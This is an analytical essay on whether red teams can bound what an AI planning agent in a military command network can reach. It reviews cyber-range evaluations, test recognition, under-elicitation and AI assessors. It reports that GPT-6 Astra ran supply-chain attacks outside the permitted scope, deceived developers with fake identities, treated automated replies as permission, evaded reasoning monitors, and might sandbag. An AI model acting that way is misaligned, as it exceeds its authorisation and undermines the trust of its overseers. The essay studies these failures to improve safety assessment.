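A red team can try only the attacks that its members think of. When assessors conclude that no more than three units can act on the planning agent's taskings, they mean that they looked for a way to get a fourth to act on them and found none. That is good evidence if the assessors are better at finding such routes than the agent or whoever controls it. If the agent is better, it may find a route that they missed, and the approving officer could not tell this from their estimate.

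### Attack simulations in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the most informative public tests of this ability, in which models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

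AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, since chance could easily produce a difference of three. The stronger evidence is that it also finished Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower includes computers that run physical equipment, so it resembles a fire-control system more closely than an office network does.

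AISI had built a weak path into its earlier ranges, so results from those ranges showed that a model could find a route its assessors already knew about. AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, the range whose results it published on 1 December. It built the range over five months with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary, reports that the review found no complete route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

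OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, took control of the research network in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

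Competent people had therefore examined a network for routes and apparently found none, yet an agent then found one every time. This was partly because AISI's own review missed a router error. The error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Supporters of measured reach could fairly reply that the NCSC reviewed a design, while they recommend testing the network as built.

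Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI said the router error meant the models started "from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login credentials. The error makes Zero Energy a poorer test of whether a model can break in from outside. But a blast-radius estimate also starts from a compromised node, and the planning agent is inside the command network from its first day.

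### What a range shows about a defended network

The Zero Energy range had automatic protection software but no security team to defend it while the models attacked. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September onwards, and OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

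Evasion may be where current models are weakest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at the company's long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its evasion score was essentially unchanged at 52%. An attacker who has to avoid notice for many hours needs that skill more than most.

Experiments with active defenders are rare. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders on a simulated enterprise network and a simulated military one. The defender had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 started. The attackers compromised the enterprise network in all ten experiments. In the ten experiments on the military network, the defender either won or held the attacker to a stalemate.

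The military result is less reassuring than it looks. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over an undefended military-grade range, compared with 4 hours for an enterprise range. The new experiments each lasted about six hours, so the time limit alone might explain why the attackers did not take over the military network. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers were no longer finding new approaches and were repeating the same scans. That may be true of Opus 4.6, but Zero Energy also withstood GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the next model. Most of the researchers also work for companies that sell AI security tools or ranges.

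In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attackers took over the software the defender used to manage its machines and sent their own commands through it. The same could happen in a command network. If the force gave a monitoring program the power to halt or redirect every drone and gun, that program would have all 20 units in its command reach, and an assessor would have to add it to the dependency model.

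An agent that takes over computers also can't necessarily move units. In the worked network, an agent with full control of the fire-control system could write a perfect fire mission, but the gun crew would still confirm it by voice. The ranges therefore provide evidence about links between machines but almost no evidence about links that run through people.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI also tests what models do without being told to. In September it put GPT-6 Astra through a simulated security test to see whether the model would attack software outside the permitted scope by planting malicious code in projects that other people install, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5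 in none. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. In a command network, a planning agent that behaved similarly could post false intelligence notes supporting its own plan, and an officer who took them for independent confirmation would be more likely to approve the plan. The 0.5 on the worked network's first link would then be too low, even if testers had measured it correctly with an agent that did not post false notes.

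GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. When an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Under the three-unit gate, the agent would not decide whether a reply counts as approval, because authorisations come through a channel the agent cannot use.

OpenAI's own test of whether a model stays within its authorised target ranked the two models the other way round. Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results may be accurate, because a model can respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. But an officer's choice between the models would have depended on which test the assessors ran, and neither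 test involved a planning agent in a headquarters.

AISI based its scenarios partly on earlier incidents. It called spotting failures that no previous model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

### Why a test can understate an agent

Testers can fail to draw out everything a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. The simplest cause is a low limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. To compare models over time, AISI limits each task in its main set of cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so that limit would have stopped it about 3% of the way through. Better supporting software or human guidance could raise the model's score further, and AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum.

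A test can also be too easy to show which of two models is more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare them did not show this clearly because both models scored close to the maximum.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that new training had reduced how often OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in tests from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models misbehaved less when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test, so part of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

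On 9 September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on the model recognizing when it is being tested. AISI called recognition of the simulation the main limitation of its supply-chain results. Assessors can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI has found that Astra models could evade monitors that read this reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to.

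Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. A planning agent in a military exercise would have similar clues, such as unit names that appear in every exercise or drones that are never lost.

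If an agent can recognise tests, the rule of 3/n for clean test records is too optimistic. When it recognises a share r of n tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other n(1 − r) tests provide evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate becomes about 3 / (n(1 − r)). With 300 clean trials and an agent that recognises 90% of them, the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. An agent that drafted a bad tasking 2% of the time in service would have a 0.2% chance of passing 300 trials if it recognised none, but a 55% chance if it recognised 90%. Nobody knows r for a real agent, and it may well rise as models improve.

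Recognising a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that suspects a simulation may attack more freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt, as Anthropic's models seem to have done in their misconfigured tests. An assessor who knows only that the agent recognised the test therefore cannot tell whether the result overstates or understates the danger.

### Which evidence weakens as the agent improves

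People who write safety cases have accepted for some time that some arguments will eventually stop working. The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues includes claims that an agent cannot do harm, is prevented from doing it, or will not do it, listed roughly in the order developers would need them as models grew more capable. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. Two years later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. A developer could therefore not honestly complete the template for either model.

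Arguments that rely on testers playing a hostile agent have a similar weakness. They work as long as the testers can find attacks at least as good as the agent's. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?*, concluded that such an argument for a superintelligent agent would require research breakthroughs.

The evidence for the worked network weakens at different rates:

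| Evidence | Claim about the planning agent | What a more capable agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reach | 2.8 units act on average | Every link probability, up to an average of 20 units |
| Worst case over known links, after removal of the fire-control link | No more than 12 units can act | It may find or create another route to the guns |
| Proved gate, for orders that pass through it | No more than 3 units per authorisation | Nothing |
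| Proved gate, for the whole network | No more than 3 units per authorisation | It may find a way around the gate or break something the proof relies on |

Measured reach weakens first as evidence because its probabilities describe how officers and stations responded to orders that the testers wrote. An agent that wrote better orders would get more of them accepted, even if the network stayed the same. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and that advice applies well to link probabilities.

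The worst case over known links does not depend on how persuasive the agent is, but it fails if the agent reaches a unit by a route that is not on the map, as the Astra models did when they disguised their connections on Zero Energy. The proved gate has the same weakness once the claim covers the whole network. An assessor who moves from a worst case to a gate lowers the number from 12 to 3 but still has to trust that the map is complete.

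Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that some route bypasses the gate, and that their search would find 80% of such routes. If they search and find nothing, the chance that a route remains is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 8%. An agent with a 10% chance of finding the route, if one remains, would break the three-unit claim with a probability of about 0.8%, and an agent with a 90% chance would break it with a probability of about 7%. Installing the more capable agent therefore makes the risk nine times higher, even though the gate, its proof and the network are unchanged.

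The assessors could reduce this risk by searching better. If they could find 99% of routes, a search that found none would leave a 0.4% chance that one remained, so the claim would be at least 99.6% likely to hold even against an agent that found every route. Signed orders and fewer connections would make such a search easier.

### AI tools as assessors

People can use AI tools to search for routes, so they do not have to match the agent unaided. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and one found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it but thought routine review would have been unlikely to find it. The search that found it cost less than £150, so a command could afford to repeat the search whenever it changed a permission or a model.

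If an AI tool reports that the planning agent can reach the guns through a forgotten trial connection, a tester can check this by sending a harmless false order along that connection. A tester has no such check for a report that no route exists, so accepting it requires more trust in the tool. For example, a force that had used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine a network like Zero Energy would have seen every attempt fail and might have concluded that the network was closed.

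To trust a clean report, an officer would need to know how often the tool misses a route. Testers could hide 20 links in the network and count how many the tool finds. If it found all 20, they could say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 86% of links like those. A forgotten connection may be different, because testers hide links where they expect someone to look.

The officer would also need to know that the tool was not sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. A model that recognised the hidden links as a test could report those and leave out a real one. A tool built on the same model as the planning agent might also share its blind spots or favour that agent. Using models from two or three companies would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data might still miss the same routes.

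AISI found in July that the best freely downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, any enemy could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Before then, a force with access to the newest closed models could search its own network and fix the vulnerabilities it found, but it would have no lead over an enemy with equally good models.

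An AI assessor would need wide access to examine a command network, and it would learn every known way around the gate. An enemy who took control of the assessor would gain that access and knowledge. The force could enforce a limit on the assessor by giving it accounts that can read permissions but cannot send orders. The force could also run the assessor on a copy of the network, but engineers who built the copy from design documents would leave out the forgotten trial connection.
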